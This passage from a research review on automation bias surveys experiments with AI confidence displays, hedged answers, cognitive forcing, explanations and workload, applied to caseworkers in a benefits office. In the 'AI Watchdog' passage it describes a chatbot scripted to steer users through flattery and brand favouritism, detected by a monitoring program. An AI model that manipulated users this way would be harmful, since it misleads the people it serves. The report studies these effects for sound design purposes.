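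According to the public registration of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the light's color depended on the average confidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave each recommendation. GPT-5.1 also generated the recommendations. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

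Red therefore did not mean that a recommendation was probably wrong. If ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests were 90%, a recommendation with an average confidence of 85% would get a red light, but 85% of such recommendations would be right if the ratings were calibrated. A red light was a good reason for doctors to check a recommendation, but rejecting everything marked red would discard mostly good advice. Green lights were probably rare, because all three models had to be certain.

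The trial cannot show whether the light or the accuracy figure helped more, because the same doctors saw both. The accuracy figure resembles the error rates that Vicente and Matute gave their students, which seemed to reduce errors without a display. McGuirl and Sarter's results give reason to expect the light to add some benefit, but confirming this would take separate groups of doctors, one shown only the light and the other only the figure.

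It is also unclear how often the light was wrong. Planted errors are probably easier to detect than natural ones. Nothing in particular would have led GPT-5.1 to rate an error the researchers inserted as correct, but a model may give high confidence ratings to its own mistakes. Ratings from other companies' models help only if those models do not make the same mistake. A display that works well on planted errors could therefore show orange or green beside many of the errors doctors see in practice.

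Finally, the overall score combines the three cases with flawed advice and the three with correct advice. A gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 4.8 points on the correct ones would also average 7.6. The same display would then lower doctors' average score by 2.3 points in a hospital where only one recommendation in ten was flawed. The researchers planned to compare the display's effect across the three colours, which would help show whether an undeserved red light lowered doctors' scores.

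### Doubt expressed in words

AI systems can also express confidence in ordinary language. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

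People who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for those who saw the AI's answers without hedges. Accuracy was 67.9% with impersonal hedges, but the difference from no hedges could be due to chance. People without the AI did at least as well as any of these groups, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising given how often the AI was wrong.

Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so they appeared as often on right answers as on wrong ones. The table shows how often people answered correctly in each case.

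| Form of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Both forms of hedge helped people avoid wrong answers but also led them away from some right ones. With an AI that was wrong half the time, hedging prevented more mistakes than it caused. In the benefits office, it would do more harm than good. If 90 of every 100 hedged recommendations were right, the first-person hedge would prevent about one mistake and cause nearly three, while the impersonal hedge would prevent about two and cause more than ten.

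These estimates suggest that a system should hedge mainly on doubtful recommendations, not whenever there is a slight chance of error. They imply that a first-person hedge would improve decisions when the recommendation has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong, and an impersonal hedge when the chance is above about 43%. The exact thresholds are uncertain because they come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions.

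Some people responded to hedges by checking the answer. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Checking is better than rejecting the advice outright, and may explain why the first-person hedge did so little harm when the AI was right.

Kim's experiment showed little sign that hedging some answers makes people too trusting of the rest. People agreed with 84.7% of the answers without hedges in the impersonal group and 79.5% in the first-person group, compared with 80.9% in the group that never saw a hedge.

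### Less checking, but too little trust

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment in which people checked less when the AI was confident. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and a display showed GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the displayed probability was 100% than when it was 50%.

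The researchers calibrated the display by comparing GPT-4o's raw scores with the known answers to about 42,000 statements. They sorted the scores into 200 bands and replaced each score with the share of statements in its band that were true. An office could do the same for its own system if it had many past recommendations that it knew to be right or wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues define V(x) as the chance that a person judges a statement correctly when the display shows a probability x that it is true. Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is lower than this, people would be right more often if they always followed the AI.

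The researchers also designed a simpler display with three signals, like a traffic light. Red means "likely false", green means "likely true", and yellow means the AI is unsure. The table uses the researchers' estimates from the first stage.

| Signal | Average chance that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | People's accuracy with the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 24% | 76% | 73% |
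| Yellow | 57% | 57% | 64% |
| Green | 81% | 81% | 79% |

Participants improved on the AI's accuracy when it was unsure, but when it was confident they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. People can do less research and still trust a hunch too much, so this result is compatible with the finding that participants made less effort when the AI was confident. Statements they reported as definitely false were true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would raise it by only 0.1 points.

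A caseworker may behave differently. An earlier study cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own judgement. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do but be more suspicious of outside advice.

In the second stage, new participants tried several arrangements. They judged 68.9% of statements correctly when they knew only the share of all statements that were true, 72.3% when they saw the full probabilities, and 72.5% when they saw the three traffic-light signals. The signals worked as well as the exact probabilities. In the alarm experiment, however, four levels were better than three. The best number probably depends on where the designer draws the lines between levels.

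Accuracy was higher still, at 74.9%, when the AI alone decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest with the display. Removing the display for the remaining cases lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the display's benefit therefore seems to have come from persuading people to accept the AI's confident answers. It reduced under-reliance, but there is little evidence that it helped people find the AI's mistakes.

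Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of showing people probabilities from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly when it could search the web. If people saw its probabilities for every decision and responded to them as they had to GPT-4o's, they would be right about 83.0% of the time. A display can improve human decisions and still leave them less accurate than the AI's. This is a weaker argument for automation in the benefits office if the caseworker can find evidence that the system missed or misread.

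### When a display should permit less checking

A confidence display can direct a reviewer to doubtful cases, but this helps only if the reviewer can resolve the doubt. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores did not improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) attributes this to people also struggling with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. If the system has low confidence because it could not read a blurred payslip, a caseworker can easily help. If the income rules are ambiguous, the caseworker may be no better able to decide, and the folder should go to someone who knows the rules better.

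The reviewer also has to act on the confidence figure. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of an AI's advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. Even a calibrated display could have this problem, because a caseworker who opens the folders marked 70% will find nothing wrong in most of them.

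A reviewer who lacks time to check everything can reasonably check confident recommendations less, if the confidence figures are accurate. With the calibrated display at the start of this section, not opening the 50 folders marked 98% would save 200 minutes, at four minutes each, and let one error through. With the confidently wrong version, it would save the same time but let six errors through, and the caseworker would see the same figures on the screen.

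The office could tell a sound display from an unsound one by checking a random sample of the recommendations marked 98%. A careful check of 50 would find about one error if the display was sound and about six if it was not. The office would need to repeat the check after each system update. Showing caseworkers the results would give them some of the feedback that Li and Steyvers's participants used to correct an overconfident AI.

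## Experiments on prompts to think first and on explanations

A confidence display shows the caseworker which folders are most worth opening, but the caseworker can still accept a doubtful recommendation with one click. With cognitive forcing, the caseworker can't accept a recommendation until they have recorded an answer, waited through a delay or asked to see the advice. A prompt to reflect is weaker because the caseworker can ignore it.

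In the earlier example of a wrong refusal, a payslip in the folder contradicts the system's claim about income. A prompt to reflect puts the question "Have you checked the income?" beside the recommendation, but the caseworker can accept the recommendation without answering. If the office requires a written reply, the caseworker has to type something, though "yes" might be enough.

With a delay, the recommendation appears after 30 seconds. The caseworker can use that time to open the payslip or to answer the telephone. With advice on request, the recommendation stays hidden until the caseworker clicks a button, which may happen immediately. In an answer-first design, the caseworker must choose to grant or refuse before the recommendation appears. A caseworker in a hurry may guess, but one who reads the payslip will choose to grant and then see that the system disagrees.

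The table shows how much time each design would add for a caseworker who would otherwise accept without checking. The times per application are guesses, except for the delay and the four minutes for a full check.

| Design | Added time per application | Per 100 applications | Per 480 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reflect | 3 seconds | 5 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Required written reply | 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
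| Delayed advice | 30 seconds | 50 minutes | 4 hours |
| Advice on request, requested at once | 2 seconds | 3 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Answer first, with a guess | 5 seconds | 8 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Answer first, with a full check | 4 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 32 hours |

The two answer-first rows describe the same screen. The design takes little time if the caseworker guesses, but then it probably does little good.

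### Forcing people to think about meals

This research usually starts from an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each one by its flavour and carbohydrate content. It was right 75% of the time, and its errors came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

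The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these people also saw a note of its confidence when it was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. Another group had no AI.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start chose the same wrong ingredient to remove 64% of the time. The forcing designs reduced this to 48% (p = 0.003). On the full decision, which also included choosing the replacement, people followed the AI's wrong answer 30% of the time without forcing and 26% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

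The next table shows how often people correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates.

| Questions | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people without the AI still did much better on the same questions. Accuracy over all questions hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67% with forcing. That drop may be due to chance, but in the benefits office, with ten wrong recommendations in 100, the same changes would prevent about two mistakes and cause four or five.

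People also found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca said participants disliked them, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. The averages show only a weak dislike. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that was not significant. There is stronger evidence that people who liked and trusted their design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong.

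The dislike was clearest among people with a high need for cognition, the trait of enjoying mental effort. They rated forcing significantly lower for trust and preference, although they seemed to gain the most from it. When the AI was wrong, the share of their full decisions that were right rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% among people lower in the trait. A greater benefit would make sense because, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, such people tend to seek out more information and process it more deeply.

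However, only the first of those two increases was statistically significant, which does not show that the two groups differed. On the easier step of finding the carbohydrates, both groups improved by similar amounts. An office should therefore be wary of concluding that forcing works only on staff who like to think.

### When more thought does not help

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, describe an experiment by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026, *Scientific Reports*). In it, 373 people made decisions about psychiatric violence risk with recommendations from a biased AI. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

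One possible reason is that further thought in such cases may not turn up a fact that settles the question. Someone who looks at a meal for longer may spot the rice, but someone judging whether a stranger will become violent may find no such fact, so a biased recommendation can still seem reasonable. The benefits office has both kinds of case. A caseworker can use a payslip to disprove a claim about income, but may gain nothing from a 30-second delay when judging whether an applicant's account of a separation is credible.

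Changing the form of the advice may work better for such judgements. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often when the person was an African-American or Muslim man. When the same kind of AI flagged features of the case instead of recommending a response, decisions were as unbiased as those made without AI.

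The benefits office could copy this by replacing "refuse" with "income may be above the limit". The change would take no extra time per application. But it might also reduce the benefit of correct recommendations, so the office would need to measure both effects.

*AI Watchdog* compares a prompt to reflect with a required written response. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and, when it detected manipulation, showed some participants a warning with a prompt to reflect. Others had to write a response to the warning.

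People followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without any warning, 53.7% with a warning that prompted them to reflect, and 63.0% with a warning that required a typed response. Only the reduction to 53.7% was statistically significant. The difference between the two types of warning could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that requiring a response made the warning less effective, but it gives no reason to require one.

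The timing of the warning may have mattered more than the request to reflect. The warning appeared when the program detected a problem, so it worked like a specific warning, whereas a prompt beside every recommendation would be closer to a general disclaimer. Following fewer recommendations was also always good in this experiment, but in the benefits office most recommendations should be accepted.

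### Advice after a disagreement

Three face-matching experiments show a less obvious drawback of delaying advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the advice automatically for half the pairs and had to request it for the other half. They requested it for only 26.5% of those pairs, but were more likely to follow it then than when it appeared automatically. They apparently asked when they were unsure, which is sensible but left them with little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the model's errors but also missed some of its correct answers. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

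In another experiment, 77 people automatically received the binary advice and could request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it for 12.6% of the pairs, and on those pairs they were less likely to follow the advice, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people requested the score when they were already sceptical, and that it did not reassure them.

In the last experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the model's advice only if it disagreed with them. They could then change their answer. The table compares this selective design with showing the advice alongside the faces.

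| Outcome, as a share of all decisions | Advice alongside the faces | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, person wrong | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Model wrong, person agrees with it | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| Person right | 92.30% | 93.17% |

Kokje and colleagues report that the selective design reduced over-reliance from 2.12% of decisions to 0.9%. But the 0.9% includes only decisions in which people saw the model's wrong advice. In another 1.92% of decisions, people made the same mistake as the model on their own, so no advice appeared and nothing prompted them to look again. When those decisions are included, people agreed with the model's errors more often under the selective design.

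For every 100 wrong predictions, people agreed with about 28 when the advice appeared alongside the faces. Under the selective design, they made the same mistake unaided on about 26, then switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one on another 12. Simultaneous advice therefore seems to have added only about three errors to those people would have made anyway, while selective advice added about 12. The exact numbers are uncertain because few of the pairs had wrong predictions.

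People were fairly good at judging the disagreements they saw. They switched to the model's answer about 59% of the time when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. But they kept a wrong answer in about 41% of the cases where the model correctly disagreed with them. They were no more confident after accepting correct advice than after making a mistake.

The selective design raised accuracy from about 88% on people's first answers to 93%, slightly above the model's 92.5%. Its accuracy was not significantly higher than when people saw the advice alongside the faces. Answering first does seem to make contradictory advice easier to resist, as the designers hope, but that advice will often be right.

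A radiology paper by Spitzer and colleagues, discussed below, cites earlier research in which computer suggestions improved doctors' diagnostic accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but did little if they came afterwards. In an office where the system is usually right, making caseworkers answer before seeing its advice could also waste some of its value.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

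A designer can try to make checking easier, instead of forcing people to check, by having the AI explain its reasoning so that people can look for mistakes in it. But many experiments have found that explanations do not reduce over-reliance, and some have found that they increase it.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that effort determines whether explanations reduce overreliance. People choose between accepting the AI's answer, which takes no effort, and engaging with the task, which does. An explanation changes that choice only if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task alone. Many earlier experiments used explanations that were about as hard to check as the task was to do, such as a list of the calories in each ingredient for people estimating the calories in a meal.

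Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, people without explanations accepted more wrong suggestions as the mazes grew. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in the small or medium ones. Checking the path took about as much effort as solving a small maze, but far less than solving a large one.

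The second study replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". These contained the same information but were tedious to follow, and they reduced over-reliance no more than showing the answer alone. In the third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was very small, and a reviewer would be unnecessary if a system could mark its own errors, but the result suggests that people rarely accept an answer they can see is wrong.

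In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. This suggests that people skip checks deliberately to save effort, rather than because their attention drifts. However, the same people worked for both rewards, so the contrast may have encouraged them to save their effort for the better-paid mazes. In the final study, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

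For the benefits office, this suggests that a one-line reason such as "income exceeds limit" is a poor explanation, because the caseworker still has to search the folder to check it. An explanation that showed the relevant line of the payslip beside the limit might cut a check from four minutes to 20 seconds. The caseworker could then check the income on all 480 applications in 2 hours and 40 minutes. With a 2% error rate, if these checks caught 90% of the errors, finding each one would take an average of about 19 minutes instead of 222.

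That estimate is too optimistic for some errors. In the mazes, people could see everything they needed to prove the AI wrong, and a wrong explanation always contained a visible fault. A caseworker can spot a misread figure from a payslip extract, but not that the system missed a second payslip or a forged tenancy agreement. Seeing a correct figure may even make the caseworker feel less need to open the folder.

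An experiment that tried to combine explanations with forcing also fits the view that people check AI suggestions more when checking takes less effort. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw only part of the explanation for the AI's suggestion, so they had to complete the reasoning themselves, which made checking more work. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary of the results.

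### Reasoning written for radiologists

A language model can produce a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested how such explanations affect professionals. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, and every case had a short description and one or two scans. Some radiologists worked alone, while others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

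| Form of advice | First diagnosis right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI (points) | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 30.6% | 63 |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 | 80.0% | 209 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% | 189 |

The acceptance figures are for cases where both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

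In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses just as often with the model's step-by-step reasoning as with the shorter advice. This casts doubt on the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. When the model's diagnosis was correct but its explanation contained errors, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, against 81.2% with the shorter advice. The longer explanations therefore seem to have worked mainly by persuading people to accept good advice.

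Asking the model to reason step by step also made it right on one more case out of 20. The reasoning group still did better after a statistical adjustment for the accuracy of the advice. But when the researchers compared only cases where the advice was equally accurate in all three forms, the group's advantage was no longer significant. This comparison excluded some of the cases where the advice could have made the most difference, so it does not prove that the reasoning was useless.

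The list of five encouraged over-reliance the most. The researchers suggest that a list can seem to cover every possibility, so people stop looking for others. In this format, the model's first choice was also wrong more often, and on different cases, where the mistakes may have been more tempting. Even so, an office planning to show caseworkers several possible decisions, with a paragraph on each, should test the format before assuming that more options will make people think harder.

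### The price of thinking in a long queue

These experiments provide little evidence about how much time each design takes. Buçinca and colleagues and Kokje and colleagues report accuracy and reliance but not the time per decision. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for how long radiologists took but set no time limit, so no radiologist had to choose between reading an explanation and finishing the queue.

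Step-by-step reasoning was about 126 words longer than the basic advice, so at 240 words a minute it would take about half a minute longer to read. That adds up to some 50 minutes over 100 applications and more than four hours over 480. The caseworker with the longer queue has one minute for each application, and reading the reasoning properly would use most of it.

The selective design requires few second decisions, on only about 15% of the pairs in Kokje's experiment, but people must first judge every pair unaided. That first judgment takes seconds with two photographs and four minutes with a folder of payslips and tenancy agreements. The caseworker therefore still does all the original work, which the office presumably bought the system to avoid, and the system serves as a second reader.

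Staff under pressure would also find ways around forcing. Riva, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM, says that people making routine decisions usually abandon systems that impose mental demands, although professionals in high-stakes fields may tolerate them. A caseworker can't abandon the office's system, but can enter "refuse" for every application and then change the answer to match the recommendation. In Buçinca's experiment, people answered only 26 questions in about 15 minutes, so they had little time to develop such habits.

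Forcing could fit into a long queue if the office used it on only a few applications. Buçinca and colleagues propose something similar, reserving it for cases where it would probably improve the decision. Suppose the office required an answer first on the 96 applications out of 480 with the system's lowest confidence figures. Full checks on those would take 6 hours and 24 minutes, leaving 15 seconds for each of the others. If the confidence figures were good enough that those 96 contained 60% of the day's 9.6 errors, and full checks detected 90% of the errors in them, the checks would catch about five.

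The office would still have to discourage guessing. Asking caseworkers for the applicant's monthly income would work better than asking for "grant" or "refuse", because a caseworker guessing between two options could be right half the time but would rarely guess an income to the nearest pound. The system could compare the figure with its own reading and send the application to a colleague if the two differed, since either the caseworker or the system would have made a mistake. As in the face-matching experiment, this check would miss cases where both had made the same mistake.

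## Experiments that vary workload and time pressure

The experiments on training, warnings, confidence displays and prompts mostly varied the remedy, not the amount of work. To test whether a heavy workload causes automation bias, an experiment has to vary the workload itself. "Workload" can mean several different things, which the table separates using invented figures for the caseworker in the benefits office.

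| Situation | Applications | Hours | Minutes available for each | Minutes a full check takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shift | 100 | 8 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Two hours of telephone calls | 100 | 8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Higher quota | 480 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Longer shift | 150 | 12 | 4.8 | 4 |
| More but simpler applications | 480 | 8 | 1 | 0.8 |

Telephone calls distract the caseworker and take up time. A higher quota leaves too little time for each application, even without interruptions. A longer shift leaves enough time but tires the caseworker. In the last row, the caseworker makes almost five times as many decisions as usual but could still check every one. Hiring someone to answer the telephone would solve only the first problem, though a manager might call all four a heavier workload.

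### Several tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the classic evidence that competing tasks matter. It reports two experiments with 40 people in 30-minute flight simulator sessions. In the first, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

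People using a system with constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those using a system with varying reliability detected 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly every failure, however reliable the system was.

This is good evidence for the attentional account, but it does not show that workload alone is a sufficient cause. The people who caught 82% of failures had the same three tasks as the people who caught 33%. Competing tasks seem to have reduced detection only when the system also behaved predictably enough for people to stop watching it. Most offices have both conditions, since phone calls compete for attention and the software performs much the same from day to day.

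The experiments also measured only omission errors, on gauges that took a glance to read. A caseworker with no calls to answer still has to open a folder and compare documents, so removing the other tasks might help less than it did in the simulator.

Failures were fairly common in that simulator. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Each participant had a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or the complex one together with other tasks.

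With several tasks at once, more people noticed the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, which fits the attentional account. But detection also declined with the simple task, where little competed for attention, and did not decline with the complex task on its own. Boredom may explain this better than overload. An office that reduced the job to clicking "accept" or "reject" could therefore cause reviewers to miss more errors, if the remaining work were dull enough.

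### Less time for each decision

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells, because some genetic tests require a minimum percentage. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to do this for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers used a real AI, and about half of its results contained substantial errors.

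Rosbach and colleagues counted a case of automation bias when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold but moved to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong estimate from the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 decisions with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% in both conditions. Because these counts are small, a rough confidence interval for the difference runs from about four percentage points fewer cases under time pressure to four points more, so a rise from 7% to 11% is still possible.

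When experts made these errors, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. That may be true, but there were only 19 cases in each condition, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2, based on the reported averages and spreads).

The evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under the countdown is firmer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Some of this extra reliance was probably sensible, because the countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone. With the AI's help, average error rose only from 11.7 to 12.2 points. Relying on the AI may have limited the effect of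 time pressure on the experts' accuracy while exposing them more to the AI's mistakes.

Ten seconds is also not very short for this task, which pathologists routinely do with a brief look. Allowing one minute for a folder that needs four minutes is much harsher. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in real laboratories usually comes from the number of cases waiting, which a countdown on single images may not reproduce.

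Other researchers have found that people do miss more of a machine's mistakes when they have less time. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. They detected fewer of the aid's errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25.

Findings on time pressure are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and colleagues in which people depended on automation more under time pressure, and work by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less. One possible reason is that a time limit matters mainly when it is shorter than the time a check takes. A caseworker could still do a four-minute check if the time for each application were cut from ten minutes to five, but not if it were cut to three.

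### Harder cases and interruptions

Having more to think about can also make a case more demanding. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested this with 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients, and each patient's list of medicines contained one clear and dangerous mistake.

For some patients, the software raised an alert about the mistake. For others, it missed the mistake and raised a false alert about a safe medicine. For the rest, it gave no alerts. Simple cases had six pieces of information to consider, including three medicines, and complex cases had 17, including eight medicines. In some of the simple cases, the researchers interrupted the students with a dose calculation. They had warned all the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to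 double-check with a built-in drug reference.

| Type of case | Mistake missed, no alerts | Mistake missed, faulty alerts | Safe medicine dropped, no alerts | Safe medicine dropped after a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Faulty alerts greatly increased errors in every condition, despite the warning. But neither complexity nor interruptions made automation bias significantly worse. If anything, false alerts had a slightly smaller effect in complex cases, where they raised the share of students who dropped a safe medicine by about 52 percentage points, compared with 66 in simple cases.

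Lyell and colleagues suspect that their complex cases were not much harder than the simple ones, because students without alerts missed nearly half of the mistakes in both. The interruptions may also have been too mild, because students had plenty of time to resume their work and their half-finished orders were still on the screen.

A later paper by Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2018), *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Task Complexity on Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing*, makes this explanation less convincing. It reports that complex cases did significantly increase medical students' cognitive load. When the alerts were faulty or absent, students who missed mistakes had a lower load than those who caught them. The most likely reading is that the students who missed mistakes put in less effort. Catching a mistake could also have raised the load, since a student who finds a dangerous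 drug interaction has more to think about.

The difference in timing helps reconcile these results with those from the flight simulator. Engine gauges keep changing, so a pilot who attends to the fuel for ten seconds may permanently miss something. The medical students could spend longer on a more complex prescribing case without losing anything. The caseworker falls somewhere in between, able to spend longer on any one folder but still required to meet the quota. Lyell's null result is therefore reassuring about thick folders in an office with time to read them, but it provides little evidence about reviewing them at 60 an hour.

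### Automation bias without a heavy workload

In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues removed workload, time pressure and high cognitive demand from their experiment to see how much automation bias remained. If a shortage of time or attention were the whole cause, participants should rarely have accepted wrong advice. The researchers showed 133 nurses and 77 doctors six photographs of chronic wounds, each with an AI's judgement on whether moisture had softened the skin at the wound's edge. Three of the six judgements were wrong, and nobody had told the participants that the AI could make mistakes.

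Participants agreed with about 39% of the AI's wrong judgements. This is a lot for people with one simple task and no time limit, but some of it is probably not automation bias. Anyone who would have misjudged the wound alone also counted as agreeing with the AI, and the researchers counted each "not sure" answer as half an agreement. Kücking and colleagues first tested participants on six photographs without AI, and those who did better on this test later agreed with fewer wrong judgements. The study does not separate errors the AI caused from errors people would have made anyway.

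Knowledge still made a clear difference. People with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong judgements, compared with 46% for people without it. After adjustment for profession, diagnostic skill and other differences, the gap was 12.5 percentage points. Participants had chosen whether to take the training, so those who took it may have been better to begin with. But the training covered wound care rather than AI, which fits the suggestion that teaching caseworkers the income rules might prevent more errors than teaching them about automation bias.

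A little extra effort can discourage people from correcting an AI even when they are not short of time. In *Bias in the Loop*, the labelling experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, people were less likely to correct the AI when they had to type the right value. Typing it added little work, but it made disagreeing take more effort than agreeing. Many offices create the same imbalance without noticing, for instance by requiring a written justification when a caseworker overrides the system but only a single click when the caseworker accepts.

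Tiredness is harder to explain by scarce attention alone. In the Berlin life-support simulator, engineering students who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than they did in the daytime. Only one of 16 tired students followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with seven of 16 rested ones. The tired students seem to have known that they were at risk and compensated for it, but this slowed their responses on a secondary task and, by their own account, took more effort. One sleepless night in a laboratory is very different from the fourth long shift in a row, when a caseworker may no longer care enough to compensate.

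### Answering for accuracy or for speed

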